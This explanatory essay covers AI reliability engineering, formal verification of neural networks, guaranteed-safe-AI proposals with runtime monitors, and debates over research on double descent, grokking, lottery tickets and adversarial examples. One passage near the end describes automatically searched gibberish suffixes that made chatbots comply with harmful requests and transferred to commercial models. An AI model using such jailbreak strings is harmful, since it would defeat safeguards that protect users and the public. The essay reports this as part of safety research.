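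More driving can also produce more crashes even as each mile gets safer. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, although its crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate is the better measure of whether the cars are improving, but the total matters to the police and ambulance crews who respond to crashes.

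Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Events of the past year support him on one point, which is that crash rates leave out blocked ambulances, illegally passed school buses and cars in closed lanes unless there is a collision. Waymo responds to the broader criticism by arguing that its crash rates could not be so low unless its cars could handle many of the difficult situations that people face. This is convincing for common dangers, such as a driver running a red light, but much less so for events that have happened once or twice.

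Growth also has an advantage, because one software update can correct a mistake in every car. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argued in 2017 that widespread use would make the cars learn faster and become safer sooner. By Waymo's figures, replacing human drivers over those 271 million miles prevented about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which would have happened if the company had waited for perfect software. But the argument for early release depends on developers fixing the failures they discover, and after Waymo updated its cars, they again passed school buses and entered closed lanes.

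Waymo plans to open soon in Toronto, Tokyo, London and Madrid. People drive on the left in London and Tokyo. The five US areas in Waymo's safety data have no appreciable snow, so the American record is weak evidence about how the cars would handle a Toronto winter.

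## What can engineering and proof add where tests cannot reach?

Waymo learned how safe its cars are largely by driving them on public roads. Regulators do not let the makers of airliners or nuclear power stations learn this way, and they demand failure rates too low for any test to confirm. Engineers in these industries therefore also rely on their knowledge of how a system is built, and can sometimes prove that part of it behaves as intended.

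Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### Failure targets

Aviation regulators limit how often each failure of an aircraft's systems may happen, and the limit depends on the likely consequences.

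| Consequences of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

The regulators arrived at one in a billion by rough arithmetic. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. This method only works if engineers can estimate fairly well how many things can go wrong, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose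 chatbot.

Other industries use safety integrity levels. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four of them for protective equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. A level 1 system must work in at least nine emergencies out of ten. Each further level allows a tenth as many failures, so a level 4 system must fail in fewer than one emergency in 10,000. Engineers choose a level based on how much the risk has to fall. If a plant would explode once in ten years without the shutdown system, and the acceptable rate is once in 10,000 years, the system must fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, which is level 3.

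Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, as a framework of this type. But those levels sorted AI models by how dangerous their abilities were and did not set a numerical failure rate.

### Calculating from the parts

Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft can land with either of two hydraulic systems, and fleet records show that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the target of once in a billion. But hydraulic systems, like separately written programs, can fail together. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, the aircraft loses both about once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times worse than the target.

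Engineers therefore look in the design for evidence that the two systems are independent. They check for shared pipes, power supplies and software, and keep the systems physically apart. They can still miss a shared weakness. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together in the tail. The plane crash-landed, and 112 people died.

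Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using redundancy in AI as well, for example by having a car detect objects separately with cameras and radar, or by having several models screen for malicious requests. The first example is easier to justify, because engineers understand why fog affects a camera much more than a radar. But two language models trained on much the same text may share weaknesses that nobody can find by studying a diagram.

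Engineers also try to make failures harmless. A train's air brakes need pressure to stay off, so a burst pipe stops the train. The equivalent for an AI system is often to stop and ask a person, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour when the system's reasoning is incomplete. But a response that is usually safe can sometimes be dangerous, as when Waymo's stopped cars blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

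### What carries over to learned systems

In their September 2026 survey of reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues argue that established methods still apply if engineers reinterpret some terms.

| | Ordinary machine | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Stress in a test | Heat, vibration, heavy loads | Reworded requests, corrupted memory, failing tools |
| Amount of use | Hours of operation | Miles, hours of tasks, or uses of a tool |
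| Repair | Replacing a part | Retraining the model or tightening its permissions |

The new meaning of "repair" causes the most trouble, because retraining a model to correct one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere, whereas replacing a worn valve leaves the rest of an engine as it was.

Incident reporting carries over well if companies also record how much they use the system. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when a test car in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224, but it also drove by far the most miles, so its rate of 0.08 per 1,000 miles was the lowest of the four companies. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.59. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2%, too little to distinguish from chance, and Pan and colleagues think the honest response would have been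 to keep monitoring rather than report progress. They also note that these events are not crashes, and that the count excludes dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

Other methods assume a design that people can inspect. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine part by part, asking how each could fail and what would happen next. Pan and colleagues adapt this to AI agents, and it works well for the parts around the model, such as its tools, memory and permissions. For the model itself, the entries are much vaguer. An engineer who reads "brittleness", caused by a reliance on surface cues, doesn't know where to look, as they would with a corroded valve. The strictest rules for aircraft software also require developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody wrote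 any of them to meet a requirement.

Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting what the model can do. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it as little authority as an untrusted program. Separate software, which the agent cannot switch off, checks each payment, deletion or message against a list of what the task allows. This software can be short and conventional, so people can inspect it, test it thoroughly or even prove it correct. But it prevents only the harms that somebody has described as forbidden actions. For example, a limit of $500 per refund prevents a mistaken refund of $5,000, but not a thousand mistaken refunds of $50.

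### Safety cases and legal requirements

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to identify the main dangers and argue that it has controlled them, and the regulator examines the argument.

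Pan and colleagues offer a similar outline for AI, which they advise developers to complete before giving a system more autonomy. Developers define failure, state the operating conditions and give evidence, as any reliability claim requires, and also say what the system is for and how they will monitor it. Completing the outline makes them say which unusual situations they have covered and which they have excluded, so that critics can challenge those choices.

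A safety case is of little use if its writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the writers had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that the aircraft was safe.

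The EU's AI Act shares several elements with the aviation rules, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Article 15 suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to make high-risk systems robust, and it requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions. Other articles require risk management, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. The Act says systems must be "as resilient as possible", which a developer and a regulator could interpret very differently, so its effect will depend largely on the technical standards that accompany it.

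The standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, is more specific about unusual cases. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in a costume. Developers who follow it work to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones.

### A proof about a very small network

Engineers can sometimes replace part of this argument with a mathematical proof. A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. A common type of neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise.

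Consider an invented network that tells a car when to brake. Its inputs are the car's speed, x, and its distance from an obstacle, y, both in convenient units. It has two neurons, and its output is the first minus the second:

first neuron = max(0, 2x − y)

second neuron = max(0, x + y − 2)

The car brakes if the output is above 0.25. The task is to prove that it brakes at every speed from 1 to 2 and every distance from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many such combinations, so no set of tests could include them all.

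Interval bound propagation solves the problem by carrying the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The first neuron is lowest when the car is slow and the obstacle is far away, which gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. For the second neuron, x + y − 2 lies between −1 and 1, and the network sets negative values to zero, so the range becomes 0 to 1. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 4 − 0 = 4.

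This doesn't prove that the car brakes, because it still allows an output between 0 and 0.25. The actual output is never below 1. The calculation underestimates the minimum output because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, which occurs only at a speed of 1, with the second neuron's highest value, which occurs only at a speed of 2. Dividing the speeds into two ranges reduces the error.

| Speed | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
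|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

In both halves the output is at least 0.5, so the car always brakes.

The calculated range can be too wide but never too narrow. If every value in the range has the desired property, so does every output of the real network, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Researchers call such a method sound. It is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove something true, as the first calculation did.

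### Why larger networks are harder

The error grows as a range passes through more layers. Take a layer that turns two numbers, a and b, into a + b and a − b. Two such layers produce 2a and 2b, so if a and b start between −1 and 1, the true results are between −2 and 2. Interval calculations give −2 to 2 after the first layer and −4 to 4 after the second, because they ignore the fact that a + b and a − b depend on the same two numbers. The true range doubles every two layers while the calculated one quadruples. After 20 layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

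Better methods track such connections. A zonotope is a shape that records how several values depend on the same underlying variables, and it would follow all 20 of these layers exactly. But it can only approximate a neuron whose total might be positive or negative. A verifier, a program that looks for these proofs, can treat the two possibilities as separate cases. Twenty such neurons can produce about a million cases, though many proofs need far fewer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on every network. For large networks, they usually accept an incomplete method.

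Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe calculating interval bounds during training and adjusting the network to keep them narrow.

Training for these guarantees tends to reduce accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a network trained with such bounds to classify small colour images. The network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the test images, a verifier proved that it would still be correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of the full scale. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved this for 35.5% of all the test images.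 Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, but without any guarantee.

### What verifiers could prove by 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. In each, verifiers had a limited time to determine whether a network had a certain property for every input in a stated range. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

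Those networks were mostly much smaller than the ones people use every day. Some of the best-known, the ACAS Xu networks, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the verifiers had under two minutes for each property. The largest network, VGG-16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 problems about it allowed only one pixel to change. The competition also included vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Researchers had shrunk these to 68,000 to 76,000 parameters to make proofs feasible, and the shrunken versions classified only about 60% of images correctly.

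Nobody can yet verify a whole modern language model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main methods still work only on small networks, and that researchers lack a good mathematical description of changes that preserve a text's meaning.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved some properties of attention in the first layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. In the second of the model's 12 layers, the paper's method succeeded in 47.9% of cases for very small disturbances, while an established method succeeded in 0.2%. These proofs don't guarantee anything about what GPT-2 writes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has a more modest goal, a guaranteed upper limit on the probability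 of an unsafe answer, whereas importance sampling only estimates that probability.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The mathematics also often treats numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an input very close to the boundary can be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

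A correct proof may also cover the wrong inputs. One set of problems in the competition concerns a small network that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers reworded each question in several ways and used another model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. A verifier must then prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing those lists. The box includes points that no sentence would produce, and a wording that nobody thought of may fall outside it.

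### An old dispute about program proofs

Computer scientists were debating the value of such proofs long before they tried to verify neural networks. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used it. They said nobody does this with proofs about programs, which are long and boring, and concluded that such proofs would do little to increase confidence in software.

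James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about a program as a mathematical object, but how the program runs on a computer also depends on the chips and wiring, which people can learn about only from experience. Many researchers in the field were furious, and some protested that they had never claimed otherwise.

Later experience supports both sides. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, by giving them random programs. They found bugs in every compiler they tried, including CompCert, even though its developers had proved most of it correct. But CompCert's bugs were outside the part that the proof covered, and the researchers found none inside that part after six years of computing time.

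seL4, the core of an operating system, is a similar case. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme at the British government agency ARIA, reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. In 2018, however, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to steal data by exploiting how processors work ahead of the program. The seL4 proofs didn't cover these attacks because their model of the processor left out such effects.

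### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using proofs to control powerful AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. In a power grid, the world model might describe electricity demand and the capacity of each line, and the specification might forbid overloading a line. The verifier can check each command before the grid carries it out, so nobody has to understand how the AI system chose it.

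The best-known criticism comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software testing tool. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for existing verifiers. Checking the outputs instead avoids that problem, but it is still difficult to show that the world model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

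Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports verification as one method among several, and he likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. But he doubts that such software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

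The 2026 competition includes an example of the difficulty he describes, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Nobody can write a formula for every image the camera might take, so researchers attached a second network that generates images from four numbers. Two describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent variations in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers every image the second network can generate, but it doesn't cover snow-covered taxiways if that network never learned to generate them.

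Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen. A model might specify only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that could be enough to prove the machine safe. For DNA, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the whole body. Interval bounds work the same way, since they include every real output along with some impossible ones.

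Ammann would also add protection in case the world model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if they differ. The verifier then only has to prove that the AI system will stay in situations from which the cautious system can recover, which may mean looking just a couple of steps ahead.

Critics doubted that anyone could build useful models of this kind. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* added that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Another comment asked how a model could include everything an AI system might do to people's minds. Ammann had conceded much of this point in the post, accepting that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or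 problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommending it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 10,000 steps, this guarantee is 99% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 10,000. Engineers would have to estimate ε largely by observation. By the rule of three, showing that ε is below one in a million would take about three million independent steps without an error, including some in the unusual conditions where the model is most likely to be wrong.

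ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and moved £18 million from it to tools for modelling and proof, partly because AI was improving faster than expected. ARIA (2025) says these tools should help verify software, hardware and control systems for physical equipment. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where the objection about world models is weakest, because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a biological virus's.

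### When proofs become cheap

The original proof of seL4 covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but it was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI is greatly reducing the effort such work takes. AI systems now prove major theorems, and a program called Lean checked OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture step by step. AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made one called Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers.

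This largely answers De Millo and his colleagues' complaint that nobody reads proofs about programs, because a small, well-tested program can now check every step. But people still have to read the statement being proved. Mathematicians had agreed for years on what the polynomial Hirsch conjecture meant, but new software has no such agreed statement, and it is easy to get one wrong. For example, a programmer might specify only that a sorting program must return a list in order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this specification, because nothing in it requires the list to contain the original items.

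Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help when the statement is false. If tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for something else, no prover can show that the classifier resists such changes. Someone first has to build a classifier that does, and the accuracy figures from the competition suggest that this is still difficult.

Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and the ARIA programme is funding tools that search them for edge cases and hidden assumptions. People will therefore still need to look for unusual cases, but these will be situations that the specification handles badly or the world model leaves out, rather than inputs that make the program fail.

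Waymo's school bus violation in Austin in January 2026 shows how much a proof can leave uncovered. Even if Waymo had correctly proved that its car always stops when the software or a remote worker identifies a school bus with flashing lights, the car would still have driven past the bus, because the remote worker gave the wrong answer. A better specification would require the car to stop for such a bus whether or not it was identified. The world model would then have to describe how school buses look to the car's cameras and how often remote workers make mistakes, which Waymo could learn only by observation.

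## Has research on unusual cases repaid its cost?

Researchers who choose the wrong unusual cases to study can waste years of work. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers put too much effort into explaining surprising behaviour of neural networks that seldom appears in practical applications. They call such behaviour "edge cases", a term others use for rare inputs, such as a pedestrian in a costume. Cohen made a similar complaint in 1991 about theorists who analysed problems that might never arise in practice.

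Jeffares and van der Schaar discuss three examples: double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. By June 2025, other works had cited the three papers that introduced them 7,272 times. At the main machine-learning conferences of 2024, 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR mentioned at least one of the three.

### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expected a model's errors on new data to fall and then rise as it gained parameters, because a large model starts to fit the noise in its training examples. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall, which can occur as a model grows past the size needed to fit every training example exactly.

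*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak between the two falls to noise. The simplest case is a linear model with p parameters, trained on n examples whose inputs are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If p is smaller than n, noise in the examples adds an average error of p/(n − p − 1) times the variance of the noise. If p is larger, and training picks the smallest parameters that fit the examples, the multiplier is n/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, the error peaks sharply at around 100 parameters.

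| Parameters | Error from noise (multiple of the noise variance) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 parameters, only one setting fits all 100 examples, and its values may have to be enormous to fit the noise. But with 1,000 parameters, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest values spreads the effect of the noise across many parameters. The formulas leave out other sources of error, so they don't show that a larger model is always better.

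Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that developers rarely see the peak, because common practices such as stopping training early tend to remove it. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it either. A second fall can also occur during training, but developers would be unwise to rely on it. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on the same text did best on new text after about 9 to 14 passes, and further training made them worse.

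A related effect, the harm from repeated training data, may matter more. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on mostly new text with a small portion repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one with 400 million. Repeating a larger portion a few times, or a tiny portion very many times, did less damage. They suspect the damage peaks when the model can memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so.

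*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from repeated training documents as wasted computing power. Repeated documents made up 10% of the training text in every experiment. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when each of these documents appeared between 100 and 155 times. Training without repetition could have matched that model's result with two-thirds of the computing power. Across all the models, the most harmful amounts of repetition raised prediction error by only 1% to 4%, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of computing. A linear model trained on duplicated examples showed the same kind of peak in damage, so the effect doesn't seem specific to language models.

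The one-third figure is uncertain, because it relies on a curve fitted to six training runs. The models were also small, and developers already try to remove exact copies from their data. But few developers would ignore a problem that might waste even a tenth of their computing power, so work on double descent has turned out to be more practical than it first seemed.

### Grokking

A network groks when it gets its training examples right early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly does well on them. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small networks learning tasks such as arithmetic with remainders. The finding suggested that developers who stop training when progress stalls might miss a much better result.

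Jeffares and van der Schaar write that grokking typically occurs only with small artificial datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data by starting the network with unusually large parameters, which developers would have no reason to do.

More recent work has found milder delays in language models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model. For some groups of training text, the model's scores on related test questions rose well after its predictions of that text had stopped improving. But the model never went through the classic sequence, in which a network memorises most of its data and later improves on most test questions at once.

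Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues gave each saved version some extra training before testing it, so the original training may not explain the delay. They avoided this problem by testing smaller models directly on grammar. Each question paired a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. They separated questions whose key phrase had appeared in the training text from the rest. A model can do well on the first group by remembering phrases, but it needs something closer to a rule for the second. For five of the six kinds of grammar that qualified for the study, the models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the questions seldom produced such a long delay.

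All of this happened within the first 2,000 steps of training, so it gives developers no reason to keep training a finished model in the hope of a sudden improvement. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether such extra training is worthwhile. Their models had to combine two facts. For example, a model trained on who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. One model learned its training examples in about 100,000 steps but took a million to reliably combine facts it had seen only separately. When the researchers added examples that used those facts in combinations, a model learned to combine them reliably within 300,000 steps, and by the same internal route. Longer training therefore substituted for more data, so it is useful mainly when data are scarce.

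Jeffares and van der Schaar still credit research on grokking with some wider benefits. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a network and found that it was gradually building a general method well before its test score jumped. This gives researchers a reason to measure what happens inside a network instead of relying on its score. Another group investigating grokking found a numerical weakness in softmax, a standard function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and developed a more stable version.

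### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could do just as well if trained alone. To find this "winning ticket", they trained the whole network, removed the least important connections, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again.

Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that the lottery ticket hypothesis is probably true. But finding the tickets this way requires training the large network first, so it saves no training computation, and nobody has found a practical way to identify them in advance. Even if somebody did, modern chips might not run such sparse networks much faster. In 2023 Frankle himself said that people should no longer be working on lottery tickets, although he thought the original paper still had lessons for how to do science.

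The idea that a small part of a network is responsible for most of its performance has lasted better. Jeffares and van der Schaar think it influenced methods that adapt a model by changing only a few of its parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, changes only a small part of a language model, and that training this part alone works about as well as training the whole model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even randomly chosen parts are enough for one form of reinforcement learning. If that is right, training a small part is enough, but it doesn't have to be a particular part, at least when the model has already had most of its training.

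### Narrow and broad explanations

Jeffares and van der Schaar still want researchers to study these oddities. They object to narrow explanations, which fit one oddity and predict nothing else, and prefer broad theories that also apply to ordinary networks. Double descent, for instance, led researchers to reconsider the general belief that once a model begins to overfit, it will only get worse as it grows.

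Researchers parodied narrow explanations by rounding a network's parameters and counting how many were prime. The count closely tracked test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking, yet nobody would expect changing the number of primes to improve a network. Searching through enough quantities will turn up one that fits a known curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for an explanation until it predicts something new.

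One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which theories will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that researchers and funders make such predictions all the time and do better than chance. This is reasonable, but it may not be enough if a few unexpected successes provide most of the value. A reviewer in 2019 could hardly have known that double descent would help explain why training on duplicated web pages harms a model.

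Jeffares and van der Schaar's figures don't show how much effort researchers wasted. A conference paper counts if it contains one of the three phrases anywhere, even in a passing remark. The three conferences accepted roughly 9,000 papers that year, so about 4% qualified. The citation counts also include papers that put the ideas to good use. Showing waste would require estimating how much time and money went into narrow explanations and what the same people would otherwise have achieved. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that these experiments need little computing power, so some of the researchers may not have had the resources to work on large models instead. They also acknowledge that their estimate of how many studies are narrow is subjective. The evidence that these oddities seldom matter directly is much better than the evidence that studying them held back the field.

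*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for studying artificially simple networks. It compares these networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can analyze exactly and which taught them what to look for in more complicated atoms. One practical result is a set of rules for how training settings, such as the size of each adjustment, should change as a network gets wider. Developers can use these rules to tune a small, cheap model and then carry the settings over to a large one.

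*Quick paper review*, a sceptical response on the forum LessWrong, accepts this example but finds little other practical benefit. It adds that developers could have found the rules by experiment or with a toy model. Since a toy model is a simple case, this is a criticism of elaborate mathematics more than of simple cases. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks that matter.

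### Tiny changes to images

Research on adversarial perturbations is a larger test of whether studying unusual cases is worthwhile. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In a famous example the next year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, and a classifier became 99% confident that it showed a gibbon.

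Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the large number of values in an image. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n values by a weight and adds up the results. If every weight has size m and an attacker shifts every value by ε in the most harmful direction, the total changes by n × m × ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically change the total by about √n × m × ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's change has about 388 times the effect of random noise. A classifier can therefore pass any realistic number of tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

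Many papers presented their proposed defences as contributions to security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that the rules of these studies matched few real threats. The attacker typically had to start from a particular picture and could change each pixel only slightly, but somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claimed to improve security to describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would have to follow the rules of their study.

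The defences often failed even under the artificial rules. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making successful attacks harder to find. The researchers completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the other. As with the repaired Go programs, a defence that stopped known attacks often failed against a new one designed to beat it. In 2025 Carlini and three colleagues wrote that a decade of work had brought slow progress even on this toy problem, and that the equivalent problems for language models are harder to define and solve.

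The research nevertheless taught people a lot about what classifiers learn. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a training set so that an existing classifier would mistake it for a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it as that class. A person would think nearly all the labels were wrong. But a new classifier trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63% of ordinary ones, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The changes must have contained patterns that help to distinguish the classes in ordinary photographs, although people don't notice them. This suggests that small changes can fool classifiers partly because classifiers rely on these patterns to classify ordinary images.

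The methods also proved useful against a more realistic threat. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted this kind of search to text and found strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Strings they found using freely available models also worked on commercial ones. An attacker has an obvious reason to use such a string, and it doesn't have to be imperceptible.

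Gilmer and colleagues were right that most of the defence papers had a weak claim to be about security, and the field probably produced too many of them. But a rule limiting researchers to realistic attacks would also have excluded the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which didn't depend on anybody carrying out the attack.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a classifier used. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by making pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard classifier chose the texture almost 80%.

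This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a pattern that works on familiar data instead of the one its designers intended. Results on images that no user would submit, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, led Geirhos and colleagues to repaint the training photographs in the styles of different artworks, so that texture no longer identified the object. A classifier trained on the repainted photographs relied mostly on shape and coped better with many kinds of distortion. Training on both the repainted and the original photographs also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures.

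Hernandez and colleagues gave their language models a similarly odd test: predicting the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated in the most harmful arrangement, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. The repetition had damaged the parts of the network that find and continue earlier patterns, which language models also use to learn from the text in a prompt. This damage mostly didn't show up on ordinary text, where the same models did as badly as models at most 15% smaller.

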